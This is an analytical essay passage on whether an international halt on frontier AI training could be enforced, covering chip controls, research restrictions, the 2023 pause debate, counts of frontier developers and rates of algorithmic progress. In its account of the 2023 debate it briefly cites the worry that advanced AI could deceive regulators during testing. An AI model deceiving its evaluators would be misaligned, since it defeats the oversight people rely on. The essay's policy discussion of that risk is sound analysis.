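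The United States and China would both have reasons to refuse. The United States would give up its lead in AI, as the authors acknowledge. China would have to accept a ban on research into better chips while its companies owned about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. It would also need American consent to buy chipmaking equipment from other members. The American lead in chips would matter less if neither country could train larger models, but the United States could still use its chips to run existing models for business and military purposes.

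The most important suppliers are in other countries, so the council would need the cooperation of the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan's status is a particular difficulty because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States could use its influence over suppliers without China's consent, as it already does through export controls. But this gives China a reason to build its own supply chain, a risk that Sastry and colleagues raised in 2024. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026, after official Nvidia exports had paused, Huawei was supplying China with more AI computing power than Nvidia was, measured by the chips' rated speed. Huawei's share of world shipments was still only about 3% in late 2025, so the existing suppliers remain dominant.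 But each year of controls gives China more reason to replace them, and if it does, a later treaty would require monitoring a second supply chain.

Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That precedent shows that rivals can agree to inspections. But those inspectors counted weapons that belonged to governments, while most AI chips belong to companies that use them to earn money, and some may be in military facilities that neither country wants to open.

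### The need to restrict research

Algorithmic progress would gradually weaken any limit on chips. Barnett cites estimates that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to sixty each year. He thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Controls on chips alone might have been just enough to enforce a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023, but they probably could not enforce a halt lasting years.

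Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on how to train AI outside monitored facilities, and research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue freely. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they defend it here only because they see no other way to make the limit on training last.

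To enforce these rules, governments would have to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994, an international centre began supporting former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills.

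The legal precedents are less reassuring. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field, whose top conferences about 70,000 people attend.

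Research restrictions are the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they concede that a small one would be harder to detect. Barnett adds that if AI systems can do the research themselves, restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less. The number of developers also matters more for research restrictions than for chip controls. Each new company that learns to train frontier models employs more people who know how to do it, and governments would have to track those people even if the company rented all its chips from Amazon.

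## The case that a halt cannot be enforced at any number

A chip-based treaty needs the consent of at least two governments, and some sceptics think they will never give it. If the sceptics are right, it hardly matters how many organisations can train frontier models. Amodei, the most prominent of these sceptics, runs one of the companies that a halt would stop. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

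The claim that a halt is infeasible and the claim that it is undesirable need different evidence. Better inspection tools or a change of policy in Beijing could persuade someone who thinks a halt is infeasible, but not someone who thinks it undesirable. Amodei's three reasons are all reasons not to want a halt: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He had argued in an earlier essay, in January 2026, that a halt is impossible.

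### The 2023 AI Pause Debate

Many of the sceptics' arguments appeared in September 2023, when Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one could work, and whether it would do more good than harm.

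They did largely agree on what a working pause would involve. Governments would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Each government would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips. Participating governments would refuse to export these chips to countries that stayed out, and would put diplomatic pressure on them, as governments do to support the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This design does not require a small number of developers.

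Alexander sorted the participants' views into five positions. None of them defended a simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter that asked for one. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

Supporters of a "surgical" pause wanted developers to stop just before AI became dangerous, and for slightly less time than their lead over the nearest rival. A developer two years ahead could stop by itself for almost two years, and nobody would have to enforce the pause. But it might not know how big its lead was, or when it was about to build something dangerous.

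David Manheim proposed a pause that would last until a regulator was ready to check frontier models. Others wanted a total stop because they expected advanced AI to deceive regulators or be dangerous even during testing. Nora Belrose argued against any pause.

Manheim wrote afterwards that the debate had convinced him a full moratorium was harder to achieve than he had thought, though not that it was hopeless. He also concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about predictions, not values. Those who expected researchers to succeed at alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) opposed a pause.

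### One holdout is enough

A halt fails if even one developer carries on, whether there are three developers or thirty. Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate (not the Peter Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), made a similar point to Alexander by comparing AI with housing. A government can restrict housing construction in its own territory whatever other countries do, but an American ban on AI achieves little if someone can train the same system in Switzerland.

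This argument shows that a small number of developers is not enough, but the number still matters, because a halt among three has fewer ways to fail than a halt among thirty. The argument also assumes that nobody can stop the holdout. But a government can stop a company in its own territory, and a developer in a small country depends on foreign suppliers for its chips. The assumption is most plausible when a powerful state backs the holdout.

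A halt might also do some good even if some developers evade it. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that the history of nuclear weapons counted against a pause, because many countries had built them. Manheim replied that more would have done so without international cooperation, and he cited successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. His reply works if the purpose of a halt is to gain time, since a holdout that needs two years to reach the frontier gives everyone else that much time. It is much weaker if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

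A halt may gain only a little time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. They also think AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This second claim goes too far, because a training run of GPT-4's size takes thousands of chips, and only a few companies can supply the parts. The estimate of months is harder to dismiss, but it applies when the leaders keep releasing models that others can learn from. During a halt, a holdout that caught up would have no one to copy as it continued.

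Other critics doubted that the United States could enforce a moratorium even on its own companies. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published soon after the 2023 letter, argued that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to impose one and that opponents would immediately sue, possibly on free-speech grounds. The government would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and it had no easy way to list which ones should. Without a whistleblower, a breach would be "nearly impossible to detect", because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many lawful uses.

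Having few developers makes them easy to list. Detection is also easier than these critics suggested, because the thousands of linked chips needed for a large training run are not "readily accessible". Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, at short notice, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order restricted access, not training, so it does not settle whether officials have the legal authority to stop a training run. But it makes the American government look less powerless than it did in 2023.

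### The actors that matter are states

No higher authority can restrain governments the way governments can restrain companies. Amodei argues that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thinks AI has so much economic and military value, and the means of enforcement are so weak, that nobody could persuade them to stop.

*Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), by internet-policy researchers at the Internet Governance Project, makes a similar case. They doubt that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would trust one another enough to stop, or would let foreigners inspect their most advanced software and hardware. Even if inspectors could reliably detect a breach, the other governments would have no way to make a large and powerful state comply. The group once promoted a neutral international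 body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that getting rival states to commit to it was harder than working out what it should do.

Governments may also rely on the companies they would have to stop. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with America's National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. He also points out that Anthropic never mentions China in its June 2026 discussion of a pause, though he thinks a global pause could not be achieved without China.

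This argument does not depend on the number of developers. If the United States and China had only one each, both governments would still face the same choice. It might even be harder, because neither government would have another developer to fall back on.

But the argument depends on both governments continuing to want a race. A government that fears losing control of its AI systems has its own reason to stop them. Neither government was that worried in mid-2025, but that could change. Alexander added in 2023 that governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did. China's likely refusal is therefore a weak reason not to start negotiating.

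Amodei himself thinks governments can slow an unwilling state. He proposes denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which he expects would hold them back for a few years. Democratic countries could then use their lead to build AI more carefully, under a common legal framework for their companies. He expects only a "slight moderation" in development, which falls short of a halt. But under this plan the number of developers would matter again, which fits his remark at the World Economic Forum that he and Hassabis could work things out between them.

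### Losing the lead, and a jump at the end

Even if a halt were possible, it might make AI more dangerous. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so careless rivals could catch up with them. Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* predicts that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories based in countries without a pause, perhaps by working remotely. It also predicts that illegal laboratories would train their models on hardware abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more to overtake the countries in it. As they caught up, politicians in the pausing countries would come under pressure to end the pause early.

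Belrose assumed that the pause would not be global, and the argument is strong on that assumption. It depends on who stays out rather than on the number of developers. If the United States and China both stopped, a careless rival would start much further behind. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* also questions whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. It argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. This responds to Amodei's wish to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, but it does not help to enforce a halt, since a peaceful country can break one too.

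Belrose also worried about what would happen when a pause ended. Chips would have kept improving while developers trained no larger models. After that, developers could use all the new hardware at once, and capabilities might jump instead of rising gradually. This stored-up potential is known as a compute overhang. A jump is riskier than a gradual rise because researchers learn to control new models partly by working with slightly weaker ones.

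The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years but only about 15% in six months. The total quantity of chips grows much faster. Goldstein puts the growth in AI computing capacity at more than 300% a year since 2022, so capacity might roughly double during even a six-month halt. Researchers could also store up ideas by testing new methods on small models.

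AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for jumps of this kind in the history of other technologies and concludes that there are none. In the LessWrong discussion of the study, land speed records count as one partial case, though the jump did not last. Something similar may have happened to the American navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers. This is useful evidence that such jumps are rare. But AI chips are improving and growing in number unusually fast, so the historical cases may be a poor guide.

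AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of AI progress after a pause. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from the point where they stopped. The post places the truth somewhere between the two, without specifying where. Even if developers catch up completely, they end up no further ahead than they would have been, and the world has had extra time to prepare.

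People also disagree about whether chips would pile up during a pause. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that supply responds to demand from the leading laboratories, so production would slow if they stopped buying. A critic replied that Nvidia had started out making graphics cards for video games, and that people would keep buying chips to run existing models. The point about video games is weaker now that AI chips use most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The point about existing models still holds, because a halt that covers only training leaves companies free to buy chips for inference, and they could use many of those chips for training as soon as the halt ended.

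A regulator could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps. A small number of developers would help, because it is easier to hold five companies to a schedule than fifty.

A pause is also pointless if nobody can use the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this was his objection in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore wants to slow development, not halt it.

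This change of mind weakens the case that a halt is undesirable, because a halt would also provide extra time. His point about the benefits of AI still stands. Brookings likewise warned in 2023 that a moratorium would delay advances in medicine, education and access to legal help. Under a halt like the one the 2023 letter proposed, people would keep the systems they already had, so the harm would come from improvements arriving late. That harm is small for six months and could be very large for ten years.

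### The policing that cheaper training would require

As training gets cheaper, a halt has to restrain more people. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes this argument against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. It argues that the technical knowledge is already widespread and that rich organisations and states can easily afford to train the best models. Better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier for everyone else. Monitoring data centres becomes less practical as costs fall, so governments would need "increasingly draconian measures".

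In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that governments might introduce those measures in stages, first licensing model releases, then restricting open-weight models and online access to capable ones, and eventually controlling what researchers may publish. They compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. The government imposed export controls and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

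In 2023, Alexander imagined regulators forbidding almost everyone to own a computer bigger than a laptop. Eventually someone would find a way to train advanced AI on a laptop, and regulators would have to restrict laptops too or give up. Belrose feared that a global pause would require institutions powerful enough to risk permanent tyranny, which would make a halt undesirable even if it is possible.

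A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that a pause would not require a sudden world dictatorship, because governments could begin by monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws, then work towards international rules. Alexander also thought the fear of dictatorship was misplaced, because global treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign them or when they prove ineffective. People who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their own laptops. These obstacles make both tyranny and a permanent halt less likely.

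Most participants in the 2023 debate accepted that any pause would be temporary. Alexander tried an online forecasting tool that predicted a technological singularity, or runaway progress driven by AI, in 2040. When he assumed drastic limits on computing power, he could delay it to 2070 at most. In 2026, the 2040 date looks much too late, so the thirty-year delay is also unreliable. Still, a halt can be useful for years before falling costs make it unenforceable, so the argument from falling costs limits how long a halt could last but does not show that a short one is impossible.

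This argument depends on the number of developers more than any of the sceptics' other arguments, because cheaper training matters mainly by increasing that number. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation is appealing and possibly necessary if superintelligence is coming, since governments can monitor a handful of actors. But they consider a catastrophic loss of control over AI speculative, and they doubt that powerful AI can stay limited to so few actors.

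People who think a halt cannot be enforced would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could help hospitals fix their software and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. These measures would still help after a dangerous capability had spread. Governments could also adopt them alongside a halt, and they would then limit the damage if a cheaper training method suddenly made the halt unenforceable.

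## How many organisations can train such models

In March 2023, only OpenAI was publicly known to have trained a model that matched GPT-4 in either capability or training compute. Many others have since done so, but the number depends on the definition of "such models". By mid-2025, twelve developers had used at least 10^25 FLOP in a single training run. By late 2026, at least 21 organisations had produced a model better than the original GPT-4. But only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, took first place on a leading capability index in the autumn of 2026.

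### Training runs above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. The researchers checked recent releases from seven companies they knew had enough hardware, and searched public leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. The list includes only models that developers disclosed, so any large model trained in secret would be missing. That is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use such a list to enforce a pause.

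Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate it. This is fairly easy when a developer reveals the size of the model and the amount of training text. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch combined the known cost of training with the price of renting chips. For Claude 3 Opus and several others, it had little more than test scores, so it fitted a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched each model's scores.

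When the researchers tried this last method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10^24 FLOP model from a 10^26 FLOP one, but not to enforce a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it.

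OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. Meta, xAI, Inflection, Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) trained two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco trained one each. A regulator who watched only technology companies would have missed Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

The number of developers falls quickly as the compute threshold rises. Only eight of the twelve had a model with estimated training compute at or above GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest estimate on the list was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. Five developers (xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) had a model with an estimate within a factor of ten of that.

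At least one more developer has since crossed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though it calls the estimate speculative. It gives no compute figure for most of the leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Outsiders are therefore losing the ability to count developers this way as the group grows. A government with the legal power to demand records could still count at least the developers in its own territory.

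### Models better than the original GPT-4

Counting organisations by the capability of their models gives a longer list. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison counted 18 organisations with a model ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few, such as Princeton University, had adapted someone else's open-weight model, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

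The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, allows a more demanding test for 2026. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI flagship than GPT-4, scores 129. By June 2026, nine developers had models that scored well above that: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, also ranked China's MiniMax level with DeepSeek among the best open-weight models that month, and the phone maker Xiaomi slightly lower. Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi were not among Willison's 18, so at least 21 organisations have now passed the original GPT-4. The true number is probably higher, because few testers evaluate models so far from the frontier.

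Several of these developers trained their models with much less compute than GPT-4 needed. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 147 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also used less compute for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 and took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Many newer models need less compute to train because they use only some of their parameters at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion for each piece of text. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the same text with all 235 billion active would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4 took.

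Developers also improve models after the main training run by teaching them to reason at length. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason this way. Much of that improvement comes from post-training and longer reasoning during inference, neither of which requires a training run as large as GPT-4's.

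A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. The two models were released only five weeks apart, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that experts expressed doubts about his claim.

The accusation that followers learn from the leaders' models is unproven. If it is true, the followers will slow down when the leaders stop.

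A compute threshold can therefore miss very capable models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 150, the same as GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. Training it took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a halt at 10^25 FLOP would have narrowly allowed it, while the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have prohibited it.

### Who is close to the frontier

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Shorter leads weaken the case for a "surgical" pause by a single leader. In 2023, OpenAI could have paused for most of a year without losing its lead, but a leader today might be able to pause for only weeks.

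The table below gives Epoch AI's scores for models released by mid-June 2026. The last column divides each developer's distance from the top score by the average rise of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
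| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

These gaps are rough, since the uncertainty around a single score can span ten points or more. They also change fast. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of developers scoring above 50 on its own index rose from two in early June to six in mid-July. Anthropic scored 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 54, and Z.ai and Meta 51 each. SpaceXAI had been last of the nine in June.

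Google was not among the six, although it is one of the world's largest users of AI chips. By the end of September, its Gemini 4 Argon had put it back among the top three. Nobody drafting a halt in July would have left Google out, so a list of one month's leaders is a poor guide to who could break a halt. The cutoff is also arbitrary. A DeepSeek model from the end of July scored exactly 50, according to a chart that Willison described.

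In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis' index with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. Artificial Analysis revised the index in October, so the November scores are not comparable with July's.

The next table compares the different counts. The model counts for the end of 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026, come from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The mid-2025 count comes from Epoch AI's list.

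| Date | Most capable public model | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1 | OpenAI alone |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 | OpenAI still alone in the lead |
| December 2024 | o1 | 24 | 18 organisations ahead of the original GPT-4 |
| Mid-2025 | o3-pro | 33 | 12 with a model above 10^25 FLOP |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 32 to 64 (forecast) | At least 8 within a year of the leader |
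| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 51 to 119 (forecast) | At least 21 ahead of the original GPT-4 |

### How far behind China and open-weight models are

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost disappeared. Both can be right, because a few points on a benchmark may look negligible and still take months to gain.

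The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends heavily on the test. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for its own model, Kimi K3, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But on a set of tax tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best American model passed 10.8% of attempts, the best Chinese model 1.6% and Kimi K3 none.

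Open-weight models are a separate concern because nobody can recall them once they are released. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure is lower because Epoch counts from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same method and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model was already well ahead of both.

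Four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag for the skills that worry people most. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from faulty hosting, since testers often run open models through outside providers. In hacking and related skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. At that lag, a skill that first appears in a closed model in April appears by November in a model anyone can download.

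If the leading American developers paused alone, they could expect Chinese developers to catch up in roughly six months to a year. A six-month pause might end before then, but a longer one would have to include China.

### The newcomers

Most of the developers to reach the frontier group since 2023 are Chinese. Some, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, are specialised AI companies, but Alibaba began in online retail and Xiaomi makes phones. These larger companies already had money, engineers and data centres, so a regulator could not have found them by watching for new AI start-ups.

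Former employees of the leading laboratories have founded new ones. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised about $2 billion in its first funding round. In November 2026 its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' index, while the leading model scored 65. Inkling 2 Mini is a small model and not a fair measure of what the company can do, but the company had evidently not reached the top quickly despite its funding and experienced staff.

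Countries other than the United States and China also have capable developers, but their models are less advanced. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, is the most capable model from outside those two countries, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles* page, which also lists new models from South Korea's Upstage. A talk by an Artificial Analysis founder, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, also names the United Arab Emirates as a country with notable laboratories.

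The number of governments may matter more than the number of companies. All nine developers in the June table are American or Chinese, so a halt at the frontier would depend mainly on those two governments. A halt at GPT-4's level would also depend on at least France and Saudi Arabia, where Mistral and Aramco have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning estimate how much computing power the world will have for AI, assume that 30 to 40% of it goes into training released models, and divide that among models of different sizes according to the pattern of past years. The number of developers that could train a model as large as the biggest one depends on that model's share of the year's training compute. In 2020 the share was 46%, so at most two developers could have trained on that scale. By 2024 it was 10%, so as many as ten could have.

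"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. For models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81. But the forecast number of new models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model stays at about 15 a year. The difference is partly because the first two figures are cumulative totals, but the medians still imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, about three times as many as near the frontier.

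Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This check gives the method only limited support, because they had set its main inputs using data from the same period. A separate forecast by Epoch AI gives similar results where the two overlap. Epoch AI predicts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and Kumar and Manning predict 24.

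The number of models near the frontier may also not stay steady. Epoch AI's central projection for 2030 is 11, but its alternative scenarios range from 3, if only one or two developers can keep paying for the largest training runs, to 56, if investment spreads widely.

Both forecasts count models, but a halt has to bind developers. The twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list averaged just under three models each. At that ratio, 165 models would mean about 60 developers, and 15 models near the frontier would mean five or six. The estimate of 60 is probably too high, because the leading companies now release models more often. Google released three versions of Gemini 4 between late September and mid-November 2026.

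## How fast the cost of entry falls

To train a large model, a newcomer needs chips, money, skilled people, data and knowledge of which methods work at scale. Some of these barriers are falling and others are rising. Chips do more with each generation. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and about a third as many of the later H100s could have done the job in the same time. But a shortage raised the price of renting chips in 2026. Leading companies pay researchers very well, but the researchers' knowledge spreads whenever they change jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, while a follower can produce some of its data cheaply with existing models.

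Better methods help a newcomer most, because they reduce the number of chips it needs, and so the money.

### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this process with a simple model. A developer invests a sum of money, i, which buys a number of operations, b. Those operations produce an AI system with performance p:

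b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h stands for how much computing a dollar buys, and f_a for how well the available algorithms turn computing into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance requires less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

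They illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet afford to train a system with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor can afford it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has trained a better system. So a capability can spread to many developers while the same few companies stay ahead. Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. Training a system to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

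The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only systems they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and kept many of their best methods secret, both of which widen their lead. But if a leader publishes an AI model's parameters, everyone else gets its capabilities at once.

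The lead of richer developers also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so richer developers have almost nothing left to gain and poorer ones can catch up. A halt would impose such a ceiling by law. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors addresses the worst risks "at least for a time", and how long that lasts depends mainly on how fast methods improve.

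### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The most familiar estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues derived it in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest central estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold, are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty on superintelligence.

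One of the two main ways researchers reach these figures is to pick a benchmark score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. MIRI did this for 13 levels of an index of ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. The weighted average across levels was a 57-fold fall per year, which the paper's title rounds up, and the median was 16-fold.

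The other way is to assume a formula that links capability to compute and date, then fit it to data on many models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. In its fitted formula, a year of better methods raises capability by about 0.30 units if compute stays the same, and multiplying compute by 2.7 raises it by about 0.17 units. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as about 1.8 such multiplications, or roughly six times the compute. Among the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate is that a year of better methods has the same effect as nine times the compute, with a range from three to 40.

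Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the main training run, so they missed gains from teaching models to reason afterwards, which MIRI included. MIRI also measured how quickly followers reproduce a capability that someone else has demonstrated. This should be faster than reaching it first, because followers know it is possible and can learn from the leader's model. MIRI's measure is more relevant here because followers are the developers that matter for the cost of entry.

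*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives estimates for individual capability levels that range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two or three models. A critic argued in the comments that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had distorted the result because later models could easily beat them. Removing both lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result, but still thought the method unreliable. Newer developers may tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Even so, the critic's own forecast for one capability level implied about a 13-fold fall over the following year. The author expected a 20-fold fall per year overall, with an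 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

The statistical approach also has a weakness. Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's essay, says one of his papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Another researcher has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

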